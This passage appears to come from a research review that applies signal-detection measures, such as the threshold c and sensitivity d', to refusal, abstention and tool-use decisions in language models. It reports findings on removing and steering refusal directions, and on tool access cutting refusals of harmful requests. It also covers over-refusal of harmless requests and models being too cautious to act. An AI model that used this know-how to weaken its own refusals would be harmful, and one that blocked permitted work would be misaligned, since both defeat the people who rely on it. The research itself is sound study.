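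A probe signal that the wording doesn't explain may still reflect the model's decision rather than its evidence. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked small models factual questions and trained a probe, just before the first token of the reply, to predict whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. Kazei compared the probe with four classifiers based on the question's words, length, subject, expected difficulty and any year it mentioned. The probe was more accurate than the best of them by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the lead was 2.2 points, within the variation between test samples.

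When predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be correct, the probe outperformed the same classifiers by at most 3 points. The activations added more to the text for predicting whether the model would refuse than for predicting whether it knew the answer. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Kazei concludes that the cue to recent events triggered the refusals, not the model's uncertainty about the answer. If so, the model based its decision partly on a surface feature, and a control that removed that feature would have removed some of the evidence the model used.

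## What a small angle between two directions shows

Researchers who argue that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately often cite the small cosine between the two directions. Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine of around 0.1 in Llama 2, or an angle of about 84 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson reports 0.16, or 81 degrees, for GPT-OSS 20B. Chua and colleagues found values between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of Qwen2.5 7B.

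A cosine of 0.1 is weak evidence of two representations until we know what cosine to expect if the directions were unrelated, and what to expect if they represented the same thing.

### What counts as a low cosine

Zhao and colleagues compare their average cosine of 0.1 between two directions with two averages for single activations. Activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and activations of accepted requests averaged −0.14. A single activation also carries the topic and wording of one request, which lowers its cosine with the refusal direction. Estimating a direction by averaging activations over many requests removes most of that variation, so two good estimates of the same direction should have a cosine close to 1. The 0.57 is therefore too low a standard for calling two directions the same, and neither average shows what cosine to expect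 between unrelated directions.

The simplest model of unrelated directions is a pair of random vectors. In d dimensions, their cosine averages zero and has a typical size (root mean square) of 1/√d. Llama 2's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six times that, so by this standard the two directions would be clearly related even though they are nearly perpendicular.

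However, activations do not vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal axes of the activations. The *participation ratio*,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

measures their effective dimension. It equals d when all d variances are equal and approaches 1 when a single axis has nearly all the variance. Random vectors drawn with the same covariance as the activations have a typical cosine of about 1/√PR. With 15 effective dimensions that is 0.26, and a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable.

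### A narrow channel before the reply

Reblitz-Richardson measured the participation ratio at the decision token, the template token where the model is about to begin its reply. The last column below gives the typical cosine between two random directions that each value implies.

| Model | Last token of request | Decision token | Typical random cosine at decision token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 62.8 | 14.7 | 0.26 |
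| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.4 | 8.6 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | not measured | 9.4 | 0.33 |

Activations at the decision token have so few effective dimensions because the units vary together. Shuffling each unit's values across texts keeps its variance but breaks the correlations between units, and this makes the participation ratio 12 to 24 times as large.

A *matched null* accounts for this by comparing a measured cosine with those of random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations. Reblitz-Richardson used one to compare the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgement, both read at the decision token. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1. Each was below the 95th percentile of its null (0.41, 0.42 and 0.51 respectively), so none of the models showed detectable alignment.

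Reblitz-Richardson goes further and interprets the OLMo-3 and Llama results as active separation, which is harder to support. With 14.7 effective dimensions, about three in ten random pairs of directions would have a cosine within 0.10 of zero, so a cosine of 0.10 is about as consistent with chance as with a network that separates the two decisions.

As a check, Reblitz-Richardson took three moral directions known to be related and measured how much of each lay in the space spanned by the other two. At OLMo-3's decision token, the overlaps were between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions. The test failed to detect a known relation, so a low overlap between refusal and moral content at this token would not show that they are unrelated.

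Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the architecture favours separation between content and decision, so finding it is unsurprising. A rough calculation supports this. If the decision channel were exactly a 15-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, a random direction would have about √(15/4096), or 6%, of its length inside the channel, so its cosine with any direction in the channel would be at most about 0.06. A harm direction from the request tokens could be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction just because the two directions come from tokens that use different parts of the space.

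### When the null itself fails

A matched null can also set the threshold too high. At the request tokens, a single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5's activations and 32% in Llama 3.1's. Random directions with the same covariance nearly all point along that dimension. Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95th percentile of the cosines between these random directions was 0.995 in Qwen2.5 and 0.90 in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. Hardly any real pair of directions could exceed 0.995, so the test could not detect alignment in Qwen2.5.

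Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation largely fixes this, but it also changes the angles. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If we divide the first dimension by ten, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. This rescaling would not change the best d' or AUC that a linear probe could achieve. Researchers need to report which scaling they used, and ideally show that their conclusion holds with and without rescaling.

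### Noisy estimates

An estimated direction is the true difference between two class means plus sampling noise. Noise in thousands of dimensions makes the vector longer but adds almost nothing to its dot product with another, independently estimated direction. The cosine therefore shrinks towards zero:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two estimates. An estimate's reliability is the cosine it would have with a second estimate of the same direction, made from new requests. Suppose the total variance within each class is 20 times the squared distance between the class means. With 40 requests per class, noise adds as much squared length to the estimate as the true difference does, so the reliability is 0.5. With 400 per class, it is 0.91.

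Researchers can estimate a direction's reliability by splitting their requests in half, computing the direction from each half, comparing the two results, and adjusting for the smaller samples. Reblitz-Richardson did this for OLMo-3's refusal direction and its precursor in the pretrained model, using 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. Both reliabilities were 0.99, and correcting for noise raised the cosine between the directions only from 0.155 to 0.156, so noise could not explain the low value. Noise is a greater concern for directions that depend on refused harmless or accepted harmful requests, which are harder to collect.

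The formula assumes the errors in the two estimates are independent. If both estimates come from the same requests, they may share some errors, which can raise the cosine instead.

### Different tokens

Zhao and colleagues read the two directions at different tokens. Chua and colleagues did the same but computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, so the token was the only difference. Their low cosines could mean that the last token of the request represents harm and the last template token represents refusal, or that the network stores the same information differently at the two tokens.

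Suppose an attention head computes the harm score a · h at the last token of the request and writes that score along another direction, b, at the decision token. The scores at the two tokens are then identical for every request. The cosine between a and b depends only on the head's weights and could easily be zero. Both directions would still represent the same quantity, and the model could base its refusals entirely on harm.

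No single head in OLMo-3 seems to work this way. Reblitz-Richardson examined the ten heads that contributed most to the refusal direction and found none that simply copied information about harm. It also took 67 heads to account for 80% of the contribution. Many heads together could still carry that information to the decision token.

In GPT-OSS, the cosine between the harm direction and the refusal direction can depend heavily on the token at which the refusal direction is read, as the table shows.

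| Where the refusal direction was read | Cosine with harm direction |
|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 0.977 |
| During the model's written reasoning | 0.49 |
| Decision token | 0.16 |

The highest similarity is no more trustworthy than the lowest. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the harm and refusal directions at the last token of the request come from overlapping sets of requests, so they are almost bound to be similar.

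A useful comparison would be the cosine between two directions for the same concept at different tokens. Chua and colleagues come close to this by recomputing the harm and refusal directions from the text of the model's replies. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the prompt and reply versions was 0.19 for harm and 0.10 for refusal. The two refusal directions were thus about as far apart as harm and refusal in Llama 2. The change of token may not be the only reason, because the reply version of the refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers, while the prompt version contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones.

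The choice of layer also makes the angle harder to interpret. Chua and colleagues compared five model families at layers chosen by a formula that favours a low cosine between harm and refusal, so some separation was likely. Even so, the directions from the prompt were more entangled in Mistral and Qwen than in Llama and Gemma.

### The mix of requests

In the earlier two-axis example, an ordinary mix of requests raised the cosine close to 1 even though the axes were perpendicular. An unusual mix can lower it.

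Take a network that represents harm along an axis u and alarming vocabulary along a perpendicular axis w. It refuses whenever it detects either one and has no separate representation of refusal. Let a share p of the refused requests be harmful but plainly worded, and the rest harmless but alarming. If the accepted requests are neither harmful nor alarming, then

refusal direction = p·u + (1 − p)·w

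In the same network, the direction's cosine with the harm axis is 0.99 when p is 90%, 0.71 when p is 50%, and 0.11 when p is 10%.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that a cosine of about 0.1 was evidence of a separate feature. A four-cell analysis of harm and alarming wording had shown that over-refusals triggered by keywords lowered the cosine.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that removing a direction built from safety refusals left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% on prompts that models decline for other reasons. A low cosine between an evidence direction and a refusal direction may therefore only show that the two concern different reasons for refusal.

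*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compares the direction for recognising questions that have no valid answer with the safety refusal direction. Their average cosine was 0.087 over 22 combinations of model and data, and it stayed low even when both directions were compared within the same subspace. But the recognition direction had a cosine of 0.40 with a direction for responding appropriately to these questions. Recognition was therefore more closely related to the relevant behaviour than the comparison with safety refusals suggests.

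### Perpendicular directions can still be linked

Even a cosine of exactly zero between the harm and refusal directions would not make the two scores independent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with vectors spread evenly over a sphere. Their components along two perpendicular axes are dependent because the vectors all have the same length, so a vector with a large component along one axis must have a small component along the other.

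*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the score along one direction can change the score along another, even when the two directions are orthogonal. Adding a harm direction at one layer leaves the score along an orthogonal refusal direction unchanged at that layer, but can raise the refusal score at later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter criterion, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected across layers.

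### A more informative comparison

A stronger geometric test would estimate both directions at the same token, from a balanced four-cell data set with similar wording in every cell. In the one-axis network described earlier, the cosine between the two directions would be 1 apart from noise. A cosine well below 1 after correction for reliability would therefore be evidence against a one-axis account. Comparing the cosine with a matched null would show whether the directions were more similar than expected by chance.

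Researchers could measure the harm and refusal directions at both tokens and compare each direction between them. If the two harm directions had a cosine of only 0.2, a cosine of 0.1 between harm at one token and refusal at the other would no longer be striking.

To find out whether the directions do different things, researchers need interventions for which the two accounts predict opposite results. The reply inversion task meets this requirement if it includes the random-direction control that Reblitz-Richardson used.

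*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests what directions do by removing them. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing self-referential ones had a cosine of 0.252, higher than the 0.1 and 0.16 that others have offered as evidence of separate encoding. Removing each direction selectively reduced refusals of the corresponding type of request.

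## Whether the threshold can be moved while the evidence stays fixed

An intervention might show whether a network handles evidence and threshold separately, which the angle between two directions cannot show. If the two are separable, some change to the model or its prompt should move the criterion c without changing the sensitivity d'. Researchers can test this by measuring c and d' before and after the change.

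### Evidence computed by rule

A criterion measured on an ordinary benchmark depends on how hard its positive and negative examples happen to be, which makes it difficult to compare across benchmarks. Dong and colleagues avoided this in their questions about using tools by computing the evidence from a rule. The rule assigns the physical situation a position v, where zero is normal, and assigns the tool a change m. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

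ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

Take a very dry room at −2 and a dangerously wet one at +3. A humidifier adds 2 and an industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3.

| | Very dry room | Dangerously wet room |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier | +2, yes | −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier | −3, no | +3, yes |

Each tool is right in one room and wrong in the other, so a model has to combine what the tool does with the state of the room. A classifier given only the question text performed at chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools.

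For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers:

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the level of evidence at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, with a = 0.5 and τ = 2, a model answers "yes" to 12% of questions at ΔU = −2 and 50% at ΔU = +2.

The two parameters correspond only approximately to d' and c. Across models, τ was almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22c/d', so it depends on sensitivity (d') as well as c. For example, when c is 0.5, τ is about 1.5 at d' = 1 and about 0.7 at d' = 2.

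### Results from 44 models

Sensitivity generally rose with model size within a family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter one. It also correlated with d' on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, with coefficients of 0.67 to 0.70.

The criterion was positive in 18 of the 21 models where the data determined it well, so most models were reluctant to recommend a tool. But τ did not reliably predict c on the other benchmarks. On When2Call, which tests decisions about whether to call a software tool, the correlation was −0.01. A model that is cautious about recommending a humidifier is therefore not necessarily cautious about calling a function, which counts against a single threshold for all actions.

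The fitted curve also describes the answers less well than its formula suggests. The median model said "yes" to 13% to 17% of questions with negative scores, 40% at zero, and 43% to 52% with positive scores. The models responded to whether a tool would help but largely ignored how much it would help. In 9 of the 21 models, the "yes" rate never reached one half, so τ is an extrapolation for those models, and Dong and colleagues use only its sign and rank. The rule fixes the evidence that a question supplies, but the evidence inside the network may be on a different scale.

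### Reluctance to act or a preference for "no"

The reversed questions described earlier split τ into a threshold on the evidence and a preference for the word "no". These are five of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested:

| Model | τ from the usual question | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.37 | 0.32 | 3.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −0.86 | 3.42 |
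| Qwen3-8B | 2.34 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.50 | 2.80 | −0.30 |
| Phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.19 | −0.74 |

GLM-4-32B and Gemma 2 27B look equally reluctant to recommend the tool when asked the usual question, but for different reasons. GLM-4-32B and the three Qwen3.5 models mostly said "no" to both the usual question and the reversed one. Phi-4 and the Gemma models that stayed reluctant said "yes" to 75% to 90% of the reversed questions, which again meant advising against the tool.

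Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns the probability that a statement is true and writes no text. Because JEV has no answer words to prefer, its estimated preference should be near zero if the method works, and it was −0.20 ± 0.24. Its τ was still 1.35, so reluctance to act can arise without a bias towards a word.

### Steering the criterion

To move the criterion, Dong and colleagues trained a probe to predict each model's own "yes" or "no" from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They added the probe's direction to the activations while the model answered 600 When2Call questions, half of which called for a tool. Each question offers four replies, and choosing the tool call counts as acting.

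| Model | c before | c after | Tool calls before | Tool calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.39 | −0.13 | 37% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.18 | −0.32 | 56% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 47% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | −0.30 | −0.33 | 57% | 59% |

In the top three models, the shift was at least three times as large as with random directions of the same length. In Qwen3.5-27B, it was no larger than with random directions, and in Phi-4 it disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the questions and measured the effect on the rest. Of the 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed every check.

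These results are weaker evidence that sensitivity stayed fixed, because Dong and colleagues excluded any strength at which d' changed by more than 25% from its original value. For each model, they then chose the remaining strength with the lowest c. A 25% margin would also allow d' to fall from 2 to 1.5.

### Training a model to imitate its steered copy

Steering lasts only while the vector is being added. To make the change permanent, Dong and colleagues trained four models to reproduce the next-token probabilities of their own steered copies. They trained on half of the tool questions and tested on the other half.

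| Model | a before | a after | τ before | τ after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 2.33 | −2.11 | +3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.88 | 0.86 | +4.5 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.30 | +1.4 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 3.47 | 0.19 | +3.6 points |

The criterion moved a long way in every model. No change in sensitivity was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that sensitivity stayed constant. Mistral's slope fell by more than a quarter, and the data were too noisy to rule out a real decline. Dong and colleagues could limit the change in a to ±0.12 only for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and Gemma's shift in τ was just under twice its error. On these questions, therefore, only Qwen3.5-9B showed a clear shift in τ with the change in a kept within that limit. Its original reluctance was mostly a preference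 for "no".

As a control, Dong and colleagues repeated the training with copies steered along random directions of the same length. These directions moved τ by at most 0.20, but they also changed the margin between "yes" and "no" 8 to 40 times less than the real direction did, so this was a weak control. The researchers therefore strengthened two random directions per model, aiming for the same average change in the margin. Four of these eight directions left τ roughly unchanged, and the other four made the model give the same answer to everything. None reproduced the shift towards acting.

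Six other benchmarks provide better evidence that sensitivity stayed intact. Some test decisions about whether to call a tool or request more information, and others test planning, such as whether one step of a recipe must come before another. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score, although the shift on When2Call was only 0.04 to 0.07. The AUC changed by no more than about 0.01 on the five benchmarks where they could compute it from the answer probabilities.

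The AUC matters here because moving the threshold can change the computed d' without improving the evidence. On QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it, d' computed from Qwen3-8B's answers rose by 0.72 after training, while the AUC fell by 0.012. The threshold affected d' because the two classes had unequal variances.

Accuracy changed as one would expect from a shift in the threshold. It rose in all ten cases where the model was initially too reluctant, and fell in 12 of the 13 where it was initially too willing.

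Training on the correct answers instead raised a by about 0.5 to 1.2 and brought τ close to zero in all four models. Some of the fall in τ follows from its dependence on sensitivity. In Qwen3-8B, the rise in a from 0.47 to 1.09 would by itself have lowered τ from 2.33 to about 1, but τ fell to −0.02, so the criterion must have moved as well.

### How much of the shift was a preference for "yes"

When "yes" means act, training a model to act more readily can look the same as training it to say "yes". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also gave the trained models reversed questions, in which "no" means act. They measured how much training changed the share of answers that mean act under each wording. Half the sum of the two changes is the shift towards acting, and half the difference (original minus reversed) is the shift towards "yes".

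| Model | Usual wording | Reversed wordings | Towards acting | Towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +30 points | −11 | +9 | +20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +7 | −3 | +2 | +5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +9 | −11 | −1 | +10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +21 | −3 | +9 | +12 |

Most of the shift was towards the word in every model, and in Gemma 3 12B all of it was.

To test whether anything besides a preference for "yes" carried over to other tasks, the researchers trained two more models to imitate unsteered copies with a constant added to the logit for "yes". They compared these with the models that had imitated steered copies, using the two benchmarks where "yes" is not a possible answer. The models that had imitated steered copies moved further towards acting every time, so they had learned more than that preference. The extra shift was small, at 0.025 and 0.050 units of c in Qwen3-8B and 0.037 and 0.074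 in Gemma 3 12B.

### Why an offset need not be a represented threshold

The probe that supplied the steering direction was trained on answers to questions with a single wording, so the threshold probably didn't vary in its training data. Adding the direction may work only by raising every question's score by a similar amount.

Dong and colleagues also tested a much simpler intervention, adding a constant to the logit of the answer token, as Villuri and colleagues had done for logic problems. For each benchmark, they used the same 50 labelled examples to choose the constant and the steering strength. The constant matched or beat steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Its success is not evidence that the network contains a representation of its threshold, and the steering result does not require such a representation either.

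The direction also depended on the question's wording. When the researchers trained the probe on answers to "Would using the tool be an unwise choice?", the new direction had a cosine with the original of between −0.03 and 0.06 in three models, and −0.34 in Gemma 3 12B. If both directions represented the same quantity, whether the decision to act or the word "yes", the cosine should have been near 1 or −1. Noise in the fitted directions may explain part of the gap, but these results do not support the idea of a single threshold direction.

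### Steering with fear

A steering direction can come from a source other than the model's answers to the task. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) derived a fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes and used it to steer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, as it judged whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Without steering, the model labelled only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings as unsafe, with no false alarms. Adding the fear direction raised the share to 75.7% and moved the criterion c from 1.35 to −0.16. Random directions and a happiness direction had no significant effect.

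Measured sensitivity fell from a d' of 1.52 to 1.03, but the test set of 65 buildings was too small to show whether true sensitivity fell. There were originally no false alarms among the 28 buildings that were not unsafe, so the original d' depends on a standard correction that replaces the false-alarm rate of zero with 1.7%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 28 would still contain no false alarms about a quarter of the time, and the original d' would have been about 1.0.

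The experiment also shows how hard it is to tell a lower threshold from more evidence. The model describes the damage in the photographs before giving a verdict, and steering only during the description produced 94.4% of the full effect. Fear therefore seems to have made the model describe every building as more dangerous, which would be a uniform increase in the evidence.

### Stating how common the positive cases are

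A prompt can also move the criterion, without editing the activations by hand. Cacioli found that sampling temperature changed sensitivity too, so it can't be used to move the criterion alone. A stated base rate is a better candidate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts they would judge came from an AI, and measured how the margin between "AI" and "human" changed for the same texts.

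The ideal change follows from Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds that a text is AI-written are the sum of two terms:

log-odds = ln(likelihood ratio of the text) + ln(share of AI texts / share of human texts)

Only the second term depends on the base rate. Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so the log-odds of every text should rise by ln 16, or 2.77 nats (a nat is a unit of log-odds in natural logarithms). Since the shift is the same for every text, it moves the criterion without changing the ranking.

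The base models moved in the right direction but not far enough. They shifted by an average of 0.18 to 1.40 nats, nearly uniformly across texts. Five of the six post-trained models moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, and their shifts varied much more from text to text. OLMo 3 Think was the exception, at 1.21 nats.

Naming the share of human texts first reduced the shift in post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61 nats, so its response depended on the wording as well as the number. Post-trained models also had more extreme margins. The shift was 0.9 to 3.3 within-class standard deviations of the margin in base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in post-trained ones, a much smaller difference than in nats.

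Sensitivity (d') stayed fairly stable. Laubrock made 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% prompts. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of them, and in the other 24 the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for both measures to move freely, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d' only three times, by 0.10 on average. Across all 72, d' changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

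This is the cleanest example of a prompt shifting the criterion, but most models judged authorship at or below chance, so there was little sensitivity for the prompt to disturb. The measurements also come only from the models' answers, so they don't show whether the base rate lowered a threshold inside the network or made every text look more like AI writing.

### Confidence and declining to answer

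Declining to answer is closer to refusal, since the model holds back a reply it could have given. After measuring GPT-4o's confidence as described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues asked the same multiple-choice questions again, adding abstention as a fifth option but stating no confidence threshold. The model abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The confidence measured earlier predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

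The change from answering to abstaining was gradual, and abstaining raised accuracy only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those GPT-4o chose to answer. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.90 on a calibration set. Assuming equal variances and the same answers in both runs, a strict cut-off on that confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94% for the same number of abstentions. Confidence clearly affected the decision to abstain, but either other things affected it too or GPT-4o used its confidence inefficiently.

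To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along the confidence direction described earlier. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The split of this effect between confidence (67.1%) and policy (26.2%) depends on the definitions used. A change in confidence was the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. A change in policy was a change in how likely the model was to abstain when the probability of the best answer stayed the same.

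The definition of confidence makes this division hard to interpret as one between evidence and threshold. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so the sign of the difference between the probability of abstaining and that of the best answer determined whether it abstained. Suppose a steering vector only raised the logit for abstaining, which is a pure change of threshold. The probability of abstaining would rise and the others would fall, and the analysis would attribute much of the effect to confidence. A cleaner test would be to steer the model on the version of the questions with no option to abstain and check whether its confidence in the answers changed.

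### Telling a model what threshold to use

In their final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stated a confidence threshold of T% in the prompt. Higher values of T produced more abstentions, and in GPT-4o the stated threshold and the confidence from the first run had effects of similar size. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

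A model that followed the instruction exactly would have an actual threshold equal to the stated threshold, T. GPT-4o's actual threshold was about 60% when the stated threshold was 10%, and about 99% when it was 80%. Its actual threshold rose by only a little over half as much as the stated one, and the model was far too cautious throughout. With four possible answers, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed the instruction would never abstain at T = 10%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at that threshold.

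Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the policy and left confidence essentially intact, because confidence from the first run still predicted abstention at every threshold. But the first run did not contain the instruction, and its confidence would have predicted abstention equally well if the instruction had lowered the model's confidence on every question by the same amount. Confidence measured with the instruction present did change, and it predicted abstention with little added by the stated threshold. The researchers interpret this second confidence measure as a product of the decision, but it could also be evidence altered by the instruction.

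Another way to set a threshold is to state a penalty for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% for a penalty of 9. If raising the penalty moves only the threshold, a model's confidence should stay the same while it abstains more often. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that the confidence models expressed in words did stay flat as the penalty rose, but the models failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice, and their scores collapsed.

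*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes earlier work suggesting that training can move the threshold when a prompt does not. One model trained to adapt to the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it, whereas models trained separately for each penalty did better than an external cut-off when penalties were high. One might expect this if the threshold is mostly a constant in the weights, which a probe on the activations could miss.

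### Refusals when tools are available

Ideally, an experiment on refusals would change how readily a model refuses while a probe measures harm. The closest is *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could carry them out with software tools. Every model refused less often with tools. The refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.8% to 29.5% in Qwen3-32B.

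Harm remained easy to detect. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on conversations separated harmful from benign requests with an AUC of 0.947 in conversation and 0.809 with tools. A probe trained on the tool version reached 0.892 on that version. The probes can't simply be detecting the decision to refuse. If the model had refused 9.6% of harmful requests and no benign ones, a probe that detected only those refusals would have had an AUC of about 0.55.

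Rodríguez and colleagues then compared refusals at equal scores on the harm probe. In all eight models, the score at which the model refused half of the requests was higher with tools than without. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates with and without tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. The researchers conclude that tools raise the threshold for refusing and do not reduce the evidence of harm.

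That conclusion depends on the harm score meaning the same thing in both settings. Adding tools shifted the activations along the harm direction, but no more than along random directions. If the tool descriptions added a constant to every score for reasons unrelated to harm, a model with an unchanged threshold would seem to have raised it by that constant. The cosine similarity between the harm directions from the two settings was also only 0.22 to 0.71, although each direction was highly reproducible within its own setting. In five of the eight models, the conversational threshold was below the scores of all the harmful requests, so the data do not show exactly where it was.

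The fall in refusals is still much larger than the modest loss in AUC would suggest, so most of it probably arose after the network had detected the harm. This could be explained by a higher threshold, or by the network making less use of the same evidence when deciding whether to call a tool. Measuring refusals of benign requests would help to distinguish the two, as with Zhao and colleagues' experiment that left out the template tokens.

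### Searching for the threshold itself

No study seems to have trained a probe to detect an instructed threshold and tested it on wordings absent from its training data. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to predict confidence instead. At the last token before the answer, these probes explained 58% of the variance in the confidence computed from the model's output probabilities and 39% in the confidence it stated in words. The activations came from the run without the option to abstain, so they could not contain an instructed threshold.

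The same researchers already have much of the material for such a test. Of the 20 paraphrases they wrote for Gemma, 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a stated threshold of 100%, and the other seven were less effective. A probe could learn to predict the stated threshold from some of the effective paraphrases and be tested on the rest. The less effective paraphrases would serve as a control because they contain the same numbers. A probe that detects only the number in the prompt should do equally well on them. If the probe instead detects the threshold the model applies, its output should change less with the stated number, as the model's behaviour does.
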